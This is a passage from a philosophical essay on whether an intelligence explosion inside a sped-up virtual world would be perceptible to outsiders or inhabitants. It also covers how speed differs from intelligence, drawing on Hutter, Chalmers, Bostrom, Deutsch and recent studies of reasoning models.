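Outsiders couldn't learn what the data mean from the program alone. If the insiders invent new languages and redesign their own minds, outsiders would have to learn those languages by tracing how they developed from ones that people knew. That might take generations of scholars, and it might fail if the ideas were too hard. But the noise argument applies best to strangers who arrive late and have no key, so it doesn't show by itself that the virtual world must become unreadable.

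### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers was somewhat more inclined than Hutter to think that outsiders would notice an intelligence explosion. In his 2012 reply, he wrote that even an inward explosion would probably affect the outside world, and that an outward one might involve at least a brief period of interaction with outsiders "(or alternatively, sudden death)". He conceded that outsiders would probably not see the whole process.

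He gave no examples of external effects, but the scenario contains one. The insiders send blueprints to factories whose machines must be able to read them, so at least one stream of information leaves the virtual world in a known format. People could take a chip from the production line and test it without understanding its design. If it was better than anything humans could make, they would know that something inside could outdo human engineers, but not whether it was a superior mind or an ordinary one that had spent half a million years on the problem.

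Hutter and Chalmers disagree less than they first seem to. Hutter allows that outsiders may see intelligence rise up to a certain point, and Chalmers accepts that they would probably miss part of the process. Outsiders could still infer an intelligence explosion from its products, as people can tell from a crater that there was a detonation, even though it was too fast to follow by eye. They would have to recognise the products as beyond human ability, which is possible for some products because checking them is much easier than making them.

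### Checking without understanding

Mathematics is the clearest case. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

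With the Lean version, people can know that the conjecture is true before they understand why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts a form of "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the new results meant.

Outsiders can also see progress in the kind of problem that machines solve, even without following the proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading AI models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, such models made the news by matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most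 famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

Checking still requires some human judgement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. When OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statements is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a group of results for which checking the translation means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

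Even specialists now rely on the checker. In December, OpenAI released two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about four-dimensional spheres. One used methods that Kim Morrison had helped develop as a research mathematician. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was excited but noted that this disproof, unlike the other, had no Lean version, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison invited readers to have their own AIs write one.

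*Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026) describes a more extreme case. An anonymous sender gave the two mathematicians about 4.5 million lines of Lean code that prove major results in algebraic geometry. Bhatt and Kollár do not say who or what wrote the code. Their computer took several days to check it, and a person spending ten seconds on each line would need more than six years of full-time work to read it. They also posted summaries written by a language model, but they had only glanced at these and did not vouch for them.

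Difficulty alone is not evidence of superior intelligence, though. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee, of Monash University, on a senior colleague who tried to read an AI-written paper about one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, blames ordinary faults. She says anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, and complains that OpenAI spread its 372 results over 719 files without proper attribution. People who couldn't understand a virtual society's work would also be unsure whether it was too deep for them, badly explained, or wrong.

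### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

The AI systems behind these proofs are only partly like Hutter's insiders, because the people who use them can follow what they do. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, so people already knew what would count as success. The systems write in English and Lean, which people can read, and mathematicians can ask for a better explanation. Quanta Magazine reported that human mathematicians directed even the 10,000 agents OpenAI used for its September result on the equations of fluid flow. Insiders in a virtual world might choose their own problems and write only for one another. Most of what a society produces, such as its institutions and art, also has no equivalent of a proof checker.

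Even under these favourable conditions, people have trouble keeping up, which supports Hutter's claim that they would soon stop understanding what the insiders do. But they can still recognise many of the results, which supports Chalmers's claim about external effects.

This kind of evidence could run out. The stock of famous open problems is limited, and two systems that could each solve all of them would look equally good, even if one was far more intelligent than the other. People could set harder problems, but only if they could state them and check the answers. They might therefore see that machines had passed the human level but be unable to tell AI+ from AI++.

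## What the inhabitants would notice

Hutter thinks the inhabitants might not notice the acceleration at all, because they keep pace with everything around them. Outsiders think too slowly to keep track of the virtual world.

### Why a uniform speed-up is invisible

The argument can be made exact with the model that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use to define their score. Agent and environment take turns. In cycle *k* the environment sends an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action *a*ₖ. The agent's whole life is then a sequence:

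*o*₁*r*₁*a*₁ *o*₂*r*₂*a*₂ *o*₃*r*₃*a*₃ …

The agent is a rule, π, that gives the probability of each possible action after any history. The environment is a rule, μ, that does the same for observations and rewards. The cycles are numbered in order, but the numbers don't measure clock time.

Let cycle *k* last *d*ₖ seconds by a clock in the physical world. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities that π and μ assign to its entries, none of which depends on *d*ₖ. An experiment consists of some actions and a way of reading a result from the history, so every result is exactly as likely when a cycle lasts a nanosecond as when it lasts a second. The inhabitants couldn't detect the difference with a better clock, because any clock inside the virtual world is part of the environment and ticks as often per thought as it did before. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't change either,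 because it adds up rewards over cycles. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation.

The speed-up need not be smooth. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagines one computer that runs every computable universe in turn. The first universe gets every second instruction, the next gets every second one of those that remain, and so on. The tenth gets one in 1,024. The creatures in these universes "run on local time" and do not know how long the computer takes to compute each of their moments.

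Galileo similarly argued that passengers in a closed cabin can't tell by experiment whether their ship is at rest or moving steadily, though they can find out by looking outside or asking the captain. The inhabitants, too, would miss the speedup only under certain conditions. Everything must accelerate by the same factor, since speeding up only the agent or only the environment changes how much the agent can think between observations. Nothing may come in from outside, and the extra computing power must go entirely into running the same rules faster.

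Hutter's own scenario does not meet the second condition, because the insiders design the chips and wait for factories to build them. They know that each generation doubles their speed, and unless the factories keep up, they also see the wait for each new chip grow longer. They would know about the speed explosion without feeling it, just as people know that the Earth moves around the sun at thirty kilometres a second but don't feel it moving.

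### A window to the outside

If the insiders can look out, Hutter says, the physical world seems to them to slow down. Bostrom gives an example in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). Someone whose mind runs 10,000 times faster than usual watches a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be closer.)

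A glass window would be little use to the inhabitants. At a millionfold speed-up, green light would oscillate about 550 million times per subjective second, a frequency used for television broadcasts, and very little light would arrive in that time. The inhabitants would need cameras and software to turn the signal into a picture.

Under hyperbolic acceleration the picture eventually all but freezes. With Yudkowsky's equation and a two-year doubling time, an insider who has lived *y* subjective years since the start sees the outside date

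*t* = 2.89 × (1 − 2^(−*y*/2)) years.

After an inhabitant has lived for twenty years, the calendar outside is about a day short of the 2.89-year limit. After forty years, it is 87 seconds short. Hutter writes that the outside world would "ultimately come to a halt". More exactly, it keeps slowing but never quite stops, and its calendar never reaches the limit. An endless subjective future therefore fits into less than three physical years.

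Because a physical computer has a top speed, inhabitants looking out through a window would see the outside world moving very slowly, but not frozen. At a speed-up of 30 million, roughly where signal delays begin to limit a mind the size of a brain, a person outside would seem to them to take more than three months to blink. Hutter adds that outsiders would appear slower but not dumber. An insider could record a human conversation over many of her lifetimes, and it would make as much sense as ever when she played it back at her own pace.

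### The black hole comparison

Hutter calls this the inverse of flying into a black hole. Grib and Pavlov (2009) explain in *Is it possible to see the infinite future of the Universe* that an astronaut falling into a black hole reaches its horizon, the boundary from which no light escapes, after a finite time on her own watch. A distant observer sees her move ever more slowly and never sees her cross. In Hutter's scenario, the outsiders are in the astronaut's position. They live through the limiting date normally, while the insiders see them slow down and never see them reach it. The comparison is inverse because the observers with infinite time are now the ones inside.

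As far as the slowing goes, the match is better than Hutter's brief remark suggests. It follows from Grib and Pavlov's equations that, close to the horizon, the distant clock runs faster than the astronaut's by a factor of about

(*R*/*c*)/(*T* − *τ*),

where *R* is the radius of the horizon, *c* the speed of light, *τ* the time on her watch and *T* the moment she crosses. This is the same hyperbolic growth as in Yudkowsky's equation, with *R*/*c* in place of 2.89 years. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, *R*/*c* is about ten microseconds.

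The comparison does not extend to what the astronaut sees. By the limiting date, the insiders' entire endless history lies in the outsiders' past, and a message from any point in it could have reached them. Grib and Pavlov show that the astronaut, contrary to some popular books, does not see the whole future of the universe before she crosses the horizon, because light from later events can't catch up with her. Suppose she drops from rest at four times the horizon's radius towards the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which is about four million times as heavy as the sun. By their formulas, she reaches the horizon after nearly eight minutes on her watch, having seen only about seven minutes of events at her starting point.

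A closer match is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a solution of Einstein's equations in which a computer can run forever and an observer can still receive its answer after a finite time. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* describes a computer that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and sends a signal if it finds one. An observer who reaches the right point without receiving a signal knows the axioms are consistent. If Hutter's acceleration became infinite, outsiders could get the same answer from the insiders. Idealised rotating black holes contain such a point, at a second horizon inside the first. But radiation that falls in may turn this inner horizon into a singularity, and Grib and Pavlov report no definite answer on whether an astronaut could survive it.

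### Adding inhabitants instead

The virtual world could also use its new computing power to run more inhabitants. Hutter thinks that no individual would then become much more intelligent, even with better algorithms, because each has a fixed amount of computing power. But a larger society makes more inventions per year, and the society might undergo an intelligence explosion if it is viewed as a single super-organism.

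Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, but he doesn't think it's obvious that this continues at unlimited size. He also sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part in them.

An experiment with ants and people supports both doubts. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, had both species move an awkwardly shaped load through tight spaces, alone and in groups. Ants did better in larger groups. No single ant grasps the puzzle, but their joint movement works as a short-term memory, so they don't start over at every obstacle. People did better than ants on average, but groups of people who could barely communicate did worse than individuals because they settled on whatever move looked most obvious. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective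 problem solving ants vs. humans*, groups that could talk freely did about as well as their average member and no better than their best.

Moving furniture is a poor model of a civilisation because only one load can move at a time and everyone has to agree on where it goes. Scientists can work on different problems and share whatever works. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) finds a similar difference among AI agents. Teams did 9% better than single agents at browsing the web, where members can search in parallel, but 39% to 70% worse at planning tasks in which each step constrains the next.

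Copying is the easiest way to add software inhabitants, but copies may add little. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two AI agents of different kinds could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Identical agents tend to make the same mistakes, so the sixteenth adds almost nothing new. In their model, a group can recover at most all of the missing information about the answer, and the share it recovers rises at least as fast as 1 − *e*^(−*αK*), where *K* is the number of truly different lines of reasoning in the group and *α* reflects how well they complement one another.

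Larger groups can even do worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) let up to eight copies of a language model discuss exam questions. In one series on abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. This is thin evidence for a peak, because the test had 17 questions, each asked three times, and the fall amounts to four answers out of 51. The fall may also be due to how the agents communicated, since each one read everything the others had written. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents read far less of one another's work, and performance kept improving as their number rose to 128, the largest number tested.

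Hutter's doubts are therefore reasonable, but these experiments don't show that large societies must stop improving. Chalmers is more optimistic about what many minds could achieve if they also ran fast. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks this being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than human ones.

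Hutter says that individual insiders would not experience such an explosion even if it happened. They would not feel any cleverer, but they could probably tell that something had changed, because a growing population raises the number of inventions per subjective year, though a uniform speed-up does not. People today know that science moves faster than it did in 1700, although their brains are no better. The insiders would be in the ants' position only if their society solved problems that none of its members could understand.

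### Chalmers's two replies

Chalmers accepts that a uniform speed explosion might be undetectable from inside, but he doubts that the explosion would be uniform. The virtual world will probably contain some processes that have not accelerated, such as the factories or a program that has to run at a fixed physical rate because it controls a machine outside. The insiders can compare themselves with these processes. This reply succeeds, but the comparison only gives them evidence about their speed, not about whether they have become more intelligent.

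Chalmers's other reply is that changes to the insiders' algorithms would probably produce qualitative differences that show up even during a speed explosion. In Legg and Hutter's notation, a uniform speed-up keeps π and μ the same and changes only the durations, whereas a better algorithm is a different π. It produces different actions after the same history, so it can change what happens in the virtual world, and the invariance argument doesn't apply to it. Insiders might see their children solve in an afternoon, by the insiders' own clocks, a problem that no one had solved in centuries of trying. Hutter assumes that the inhabitants can build more intelligent successors, so his scenario includes the kind of change Chalmers has in mind.

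Still, the insiders might reasonably deny that intelligence had exploded, even though they would know it had risen a great deal. In Chalmers's example of a 10% gain every two subjective years, they see steady growth of just under 5% a year, and a hundredfold gain takes them about a century. The rise looks sudden only by outside clocks. This fits Hutter's prediction that insiders would experience progress at a normal subjective pace.

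If all the inhabitants became more intelligent together, they could fail to notice, because people mostly judge intelligence by comparison with those around them. Something similar happened to humans during much of the twentieth century, when average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Hardly anyone noticed it in daily life. Psychologists found it by comparing results on old and new tests, and they still disagree about how far it reflects a rise in intelligence itself.

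### If nobody perceives it

The riddle about the tree falling in the forest depends on two meanings of "sound". The tree makes the air vibrate, which a tape recorder left there could confirm, but nobody has the experience of hearing it. Once the two meanings are separated, there is little left to argue about.

Hutter's question can be divided in the same way. An intelligence explosion has occurred if later inhabitants rapidly became able to do far more than earlier ones, for reasons other than speed. It has been perceived if somebody recognised it at the time. It is measurable if some procedure would reveal it, even if nobody carries it out. Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an explosion can occur without anyone perceiving it, because an agent's score depends on how it would perform in every computable environment, including those it never encounters.

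The puzzle is more serious for Hutter's intuitive notion of real intelligence, because it depends on a judge. If the insiders become so strange that no human could recognise their behaviour as intelligent, even in slow motion and with explanations, the notion may not determine whether they are intelligent. But the insiders also have intuitions about intelligence, and it isn't clear why only human intuitions should count.

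Software is easy to copy, so someone in a virtual world could store an early inhabitant and wake her much later. She and a late inhabitant would then run at the same speed and have the same amount of time to solve the same problems. If only speed has exploded, they should do about equally well. If the late inhabitant solves many problems that the early one can't, speed can't explain the difference. Outsiders could also run the test at human pace, years after they had lost track of events inside.

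The late inhabitant might win only because she knows more. A physics student today can solve problems that defeated Archimedes, but few people would call her more intelligent than he was. Legg and Hutter treat the ability to solve a hard problem immediately as a matter of experience, and intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt quickly. The early inhabitant should therefore have time to study what people have learned since her day, or both should get problems of a kind that neither has seen. The test also needs a time limit, because anyone can solve some hard problems by trying every possibility.

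"The same speed" is harder to define, because it could mean the same number of operations per second or the same number of thoughts per second. Suppose the late inhabitant's mind uses a thousand times as many operations for each thought as the early inhabitant's. With equal operations per second, she thinks a thousand times more slowly, so giving both the same number of thoughts per second means giving her a thousand times the computing power.

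*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs for language models, the LSTM and the Transformer that largely replaced it after 2017. The LSTM needed about eight times as much training computation as the Transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better. The researchers estimate a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017's large models. A test using only small amounts of computation would therefore have missed most of the Transformer's advantage. The paper also shows that progress can look exponential when measured against one old design and be zero against another. To measure their own progress, the virtual world's inhabitants would need to compare themselves with archived inhabitants from several periods, and to run each comparison with both small and large amounts of computing power.

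Human examiners could set only problems whose answers they can check, and these might not distinguish between two minds far above their own. Contests between the inhabitants would avoid this problem, since a spectator can see who won a game without understanding the strategy. If the archive held one inhabitant from each generation, each could play the next in many different games. Consistent wins by later generations, over both their immediate predecessors and much earlier ones, would show that ability kept rising after people could no longer follow the play. The results would rank the inhabitants but would not measure how many times more intelligent the last was than the first.

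The examiners also couldn't tell whether the rise was rapid unless they knew when each inhabitant lived and chose between the outsiders' calendar and the insiders'. If no archive survived, they would have lost their evidence, but the rise in intelligence would still have happened.

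## Telling greater speed from greater intelligence

Speeding up the agents and their surroundings equally does not change what the agents do. If only one of them speeds up, the agents' behaviour can change, and it becomes harder to tell whether they have become more intelligent or just faster.

### When only one side speeds up

Suppose an agent takes *a* steps of thought per second and its environment supplies *e* observations per second. The agent then has *a*/*e* steps of thought for each observation. A uniform speed-up leaves this ratio alone, accelerating the agent raises it, and accelerating the environment lowers it. Hutter judges the effect on decisions by three different clocks:

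| Performance per unit of | Agent alone accelerated | Environment alone accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Physical time | More thought, so more intelligent decisions | More information, so better-informed decisions |
| Agent's time | Better-reasoned but less informed decisions | Better-informed but less reasoned decisions |
| Environment's time | More intelligent decisions | Less intelligent decisions |

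If a doctor thought a thousand times faster than usual, a blood test that takes a day would take almost three years of her own time. Her colleagues would see her give every decision an extraordinary amount of thought. By her own clock, she would think no more per hour than before, and she would receive very little new information in that hour. If she thought at normal speed and the patients and the laboratory ran a thousand times faster instead, the result would arrive in about a minute and a half, but a ten-minute consultation would be over in 0.6 seconds.

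Hutter expects that someone with slow colleagues would get more done if those colleagues sped up, but that even instant access to all information would help her only as far as she could search through it. He also expects a limit to how much extra thought can extract from limited information, but he is less sure where that limit is.

How much extra thinking time helps depends on the task. A mathematician who knows the axioms has all the information she needs, and more thought can keep producing results for centuries. But if an agent estimates how often a bent coin lands heads from 100 tosses, the standard error is about five percentage points, however long the agent thinks. Reducing the error to half a point takes 10,000 tosses. An accelerated society should therefore pull ahead fastest in subjects like mathematics, and more slowly wherever it has to wait for experiments.

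### Two programs with the same behaviour

If faster hardware doesn't make an agent more intelligent, perhaps faster software doesn't either. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that always gives the same output for the same input.

Sorting is a simple example. A program that sorts a million names by comparing each one with every other needs about 500 billion comparisons. A better method needs about 20 million. Whoever invented the better method was clever, but it seems odd to call the program that uses it more intelligent. Both programs print the same list, and the slower one would finish about as quickly as the other if it ran on a chip 25,000 times faster.

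The test works only if the environment waits for an answer. In Legg and Hutter's model it does, which is why two agents with identical behaviour get identical scores. In the physical world, events continue while a program computes. When there is a deadline, the slower program has to act before it has finished, so the two programs no longer behave identically. For example, a car that works out how to brake two seconds after a collision behaves differently from one that works it out in time.

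Hutter also argues that if progress in AI has come mainly from better hardware, if speed has nothing to do with intelligence, and if humans are truly intelligent, then machines with general intelligence might still be far off. He admits that these are "a lot of ifs". Since then, AI systems have proved the local smoothing conjecture and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who still accepts all three ifs has to explain how machines could do that without coming much closer to real intelligence.

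### How speed becomes better decisions

Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever someone interrupts them and improve it the longer they run. Under a deadline, such a program makes better decisions if it runs faster.

A planner that considers ten options at every step must examine 1,000 plans to look three steps ahead. On hardware a million times faster, it can examine a billion plans in the same time and look nine steps ahead. It will avoid mistakes that it used to make, and anyone watching would probably call it more intelligent, although its program is the same. But a millionfold gain in speed has only tripled how far ahead it looks, and each further step requires another tenfold gain in speed.

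Hutter notes that with unlimited computation, some algorithms find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually in search and planning. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, their performance levels off below the optimum. Only AIXI, given infinite computing power, would make optimal decisions in every kind of situation. He concludes that it is not easy to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

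### Fast dogs and instant geniuses

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, nevertheless thought the difference between greater speed and greater intelligence was profound. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's life. He called a human-like mind on fast hardware "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. (At a millionfold speed-up, three weeks outside are more than 57,000 years inside.) He thought "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster clock, but found it hard to say what it would be like.

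Hutter agrees that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. He writes that dogs are likewise more intelligent than worms, even if nobody can say exactly what makes the difference.

The world's dogs together live hundreds of millions of years every year, and none has discovered algebra. This is weaker evidence than it seems about what a sped-up dog could do, because dogs can pass on very little of what they learn, whereas one dog that lived for a thousand years could build on its own earlier discoveries. Even a process without insight can achieve a lot if it accumulates its results, as natural selection did in producing the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. A dog's mind probably can't accumulate the right kind of results, and extra speed would not change that. Vinge adds that the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it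 up.

Chalmers, however, argues that speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++, even if algorithms could hardly get any better. He is replying to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who doubted that methods of improving AI could be extended without limit. His example is a being that does the Manhattan Project's work in one second. The result would be more impressive still if hundreds of AI+ systems took the place of the project's human geniuses.

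To do five years of thinking in one second, each member of this instant team would have to think about 158 million times faster than a person. A mind the size of a brain would run into signal delays at about a fifth of that speed. Each mind would therefore have to fit into a computer about two centimetres across, which physics does not obviously rule out.

The experiments are a bigger problem for Chalmers's example. In 1944, Los Alamos gave up its design for a plutonium gun bomb because measurements of reactor-made plutonium showed that the chain reaction would start too early. The instant team would have had plenty of time to think about plutonium but no sample to measure. The example works best if it covers only the project's intellectual work, or if the team already has the data.

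With that restriction, the two examples are compatible. Human scientists could solve the Manhattan Project's problems in five years, so greater speed would let them finish sooner. It would not help a dog, which could not have solved those problems in any length of time.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named these possibilities separately, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Chalmers's being combines the speed and collective kinds, and Vinge's strong superhumanity is the quality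 kind.

Bostrom's examples of speed describe work that a person could do, given enough time. In the passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* reprints, an emulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

Bostrom also thinks that any one of the three forms of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Wilks (2019) finds this odd. He points out that fast calculators have existed for decades without anyone considering them intelligent, and that human brains are very slow by electronic standards. If speed and quality are independent, he asks why a great increase in one should lead to a leap in the other. In his view,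 better AI came from better theories and algorithms and from larger machines, not from processor speed as such.

But two properties can be independent by definition and still be causally connected. A faster calculator doesn't invent better algorithms because it doesn't do research, whereas a human-level researcher does, and would finish the work sooner on faster hardware. Wilks's own account also weakens his objection. He says greater capacity let engineers carry out computations that earlier researchers had only envisaged, and he mentions the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In that case more computing power did improve quality, because somebody already had an algorithm that could use it.

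Bostrom's claim must also assume that a mind of human quality can discover a better kind of mind, given enough time, which would be implausible for a dog's mind.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks no machine could differ from people in the way that people differ from dogs. In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he argued that a human brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program another computer can. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and people could add to both with the same technology that made the machine fast.

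There may still be ideas that people could never grasp, whatever hardware they added. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch rejects this in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes. He argues that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the limit is something else, then Rees must mean that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. Deutsch regards people as universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can, and guesses that every true AI would be one too.

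If Deutsch is right, the inhabitants of Hutter's virtual world can become faster, remember more and learn more, but they can't develop a kind of understanding that people are incapable of. So outsiders with a complete recording of that world and enough extra hardware could eventually understand everything in it.

Deutsch admits that speed can matter a great deal. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, pressed him on differences between people. Patel said that more than a fifth of American adults scored at a level where they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence, and that identical twins who grew up apart had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch attributed the reading difficulties to culture and knowledge, and argued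 that the twin studies could not control for every relevant feature of upbringing. Even if he is right about people, other kinds of minds might still be better than human ones.

The strongest reply is that universality describes what a mind could do with unlimited time, whereas intelligence also concerns how the mind does it. Chalmers made a version of this point against the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that AI++ would have to compute things Turing machines can't. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fall within the same computational class, assuming that people are computable at all, so that class includes a wide range of intelligence. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) adds that nobody considers all universal computers equally capable.

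Deutsch can answer that humans have the right program and mice lack it. But programs that can solve the same problems may differ enormously in how much computation they need. For example, a program could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and test whether each solves the problem. Given enough time, it would find any solution it can recognise. If the solution is 300 bits long, about 37 characters of ordinary text, the program may need 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests. At one test per operation, Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer would take about 10²² times the age of the universe.

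In one sense this program differs from Einstein only in speed. But no physically possible hardware could run it fast enough to match him, while a better algorithm might find the same idea in an afternoon. Calling this a difference in speed stretches "speed" to include much of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

Deutsch would probably deny that the search program is an explainer, because it doesn't understand what it finds. In the online discussion, a commenter similarly distinguishes understanding the result of a calculation from working through it with an endless notebook. But in that case, being an explainer takes more than universal hardware, so the argument from hardware can't show that all explainers are equally good at explaining.

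Deutsch's remark that people could add computing power doesn't remove the difference either, because outsiders wouldn't be the insiders' equals until they had done so. Another commenter accepts that a future self with a suitably extended brain might understand anything, but doubts that this self could explain it to the present one, any more than an adult could explain the uses of group theory in semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten.

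### Intelligence as efficiency

The search program seems stupid because it wastes so much work. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon capture this intuition by defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Optimisation power is an agent's ability to steer events towards outcomes it prefers. Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own standards, as the one achieved. If that fraction is one in a thousand, the agent has exercised about ten bits of optimisation power.

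On this definition, the quicker of Hutter's two programs is more intelligent, even though both behave the same way. Whether a quicker chip also makes a program more intelligent depends on which resource one counts, because the chip reduces the seconds a task takes but not the operations. Chalmers's instant team would be about 158 million times more intelligent than the original scientists if one divides by seconds, but no more intelligent if one divides by operations.

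Measuring intelligence as optimisation power per operation fits better with the idea that faster hardware alone doesn't make a program more intelligent. But it has the odd implication that a program can become far less intelligent the longer it runs, even as its answers improve. A program that guesses at random and keeps its best guess exercises about ten bits of optimisation power after a thousand guesses and about twenty after a million, so its score per guess falls by a factor of 500.

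Comparing agents at several levels of computing power, as in the test with archived inhabitants, avoids this problem because it gives each agent a curve instead of a single number. A faster processor moves an agent further along its curve in a given time, while a better algorithm changes the curve.

### What extra thinking time buys

Researchers have measured such curves for language models that reason in writing before they answer. They measure the amount of thinking in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that runs twice as fast can produce twice as many tokens before a deadline, so these measurements also show how much a speed-up would help it.

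*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for high-school students. Each model worked under 32 limits on its thinking, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. At 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 28.2% of the problems and s1-32B solved 24.8%. Extra tokens helped less and less as the limit rose, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, then fell. With only 60 problems, the evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than the evidence that it stopped rising.

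The point where the curve flattens depends on the problems. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on school word problems and a standard set of 500 mathematics questions was flat from 256 tokens, the smallest limit tested. On the harder competition problems, accuracy never levelled off, because some attempts did not converge on an answer at any limit. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 19 models. Accuracy rises quickly as computation grows exponentially, then levels off. On the easier tests, this happens at less than 10¹⁶ operations per question, the number Hutter gives as his upper estimate of what a human brain performs in one second.

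A simple formula shows why accuracy might level off. Suppose that each block of thinking gives a fresh chance *q* of solving a problem. As *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) sets out, the chance of success after *K* blocks is then

1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*.

With *q* = 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 blocks and over 99% after 500. If *q* = 0, the chance stays at zero, as it does for the dog. On a test with problems of both kinds, the curve rises until the model has solved every problem it can, then goes flat.

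However, the paper presents this formula as too simple, because an unfinished attempt may already contain a good strategy that needs only more work to become a proof. In that case, the next block is worth more than a fresh start. A model can also use the same number of tokens for one long line of reasoning, for many separate attempts, or for a search through partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that these methods fail in different ways and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable. Making many attempts helps only if the model or someone else can pick out the right answer.

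If one of these models has reached the flat part of its curve, running it a thousand times faster gives the same answers sooner. The plateau is specific to that model, though, since stronger models solve many of the problems it misses. It is also specific to exam conditions, where the model cannot look anything up, run experiments or retrain itself between questions. The inhabitants of a virtual world could use their extra time to learn and improve their methods, so their progress need not level off at the same point. Genewein and colleagues expect faster processing to give AI a major advantage over biological minds even with diminishing returns, because more computation can deepen a line of thought and let many run in parallel.

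### Leaving the word to stipulation

Chalmers agrees with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and cites his instant Manhattan Project as an example. He suggests that people may still be able to tell improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms "reasonably well", and can then stipulate which of them count as increases in intelligence.

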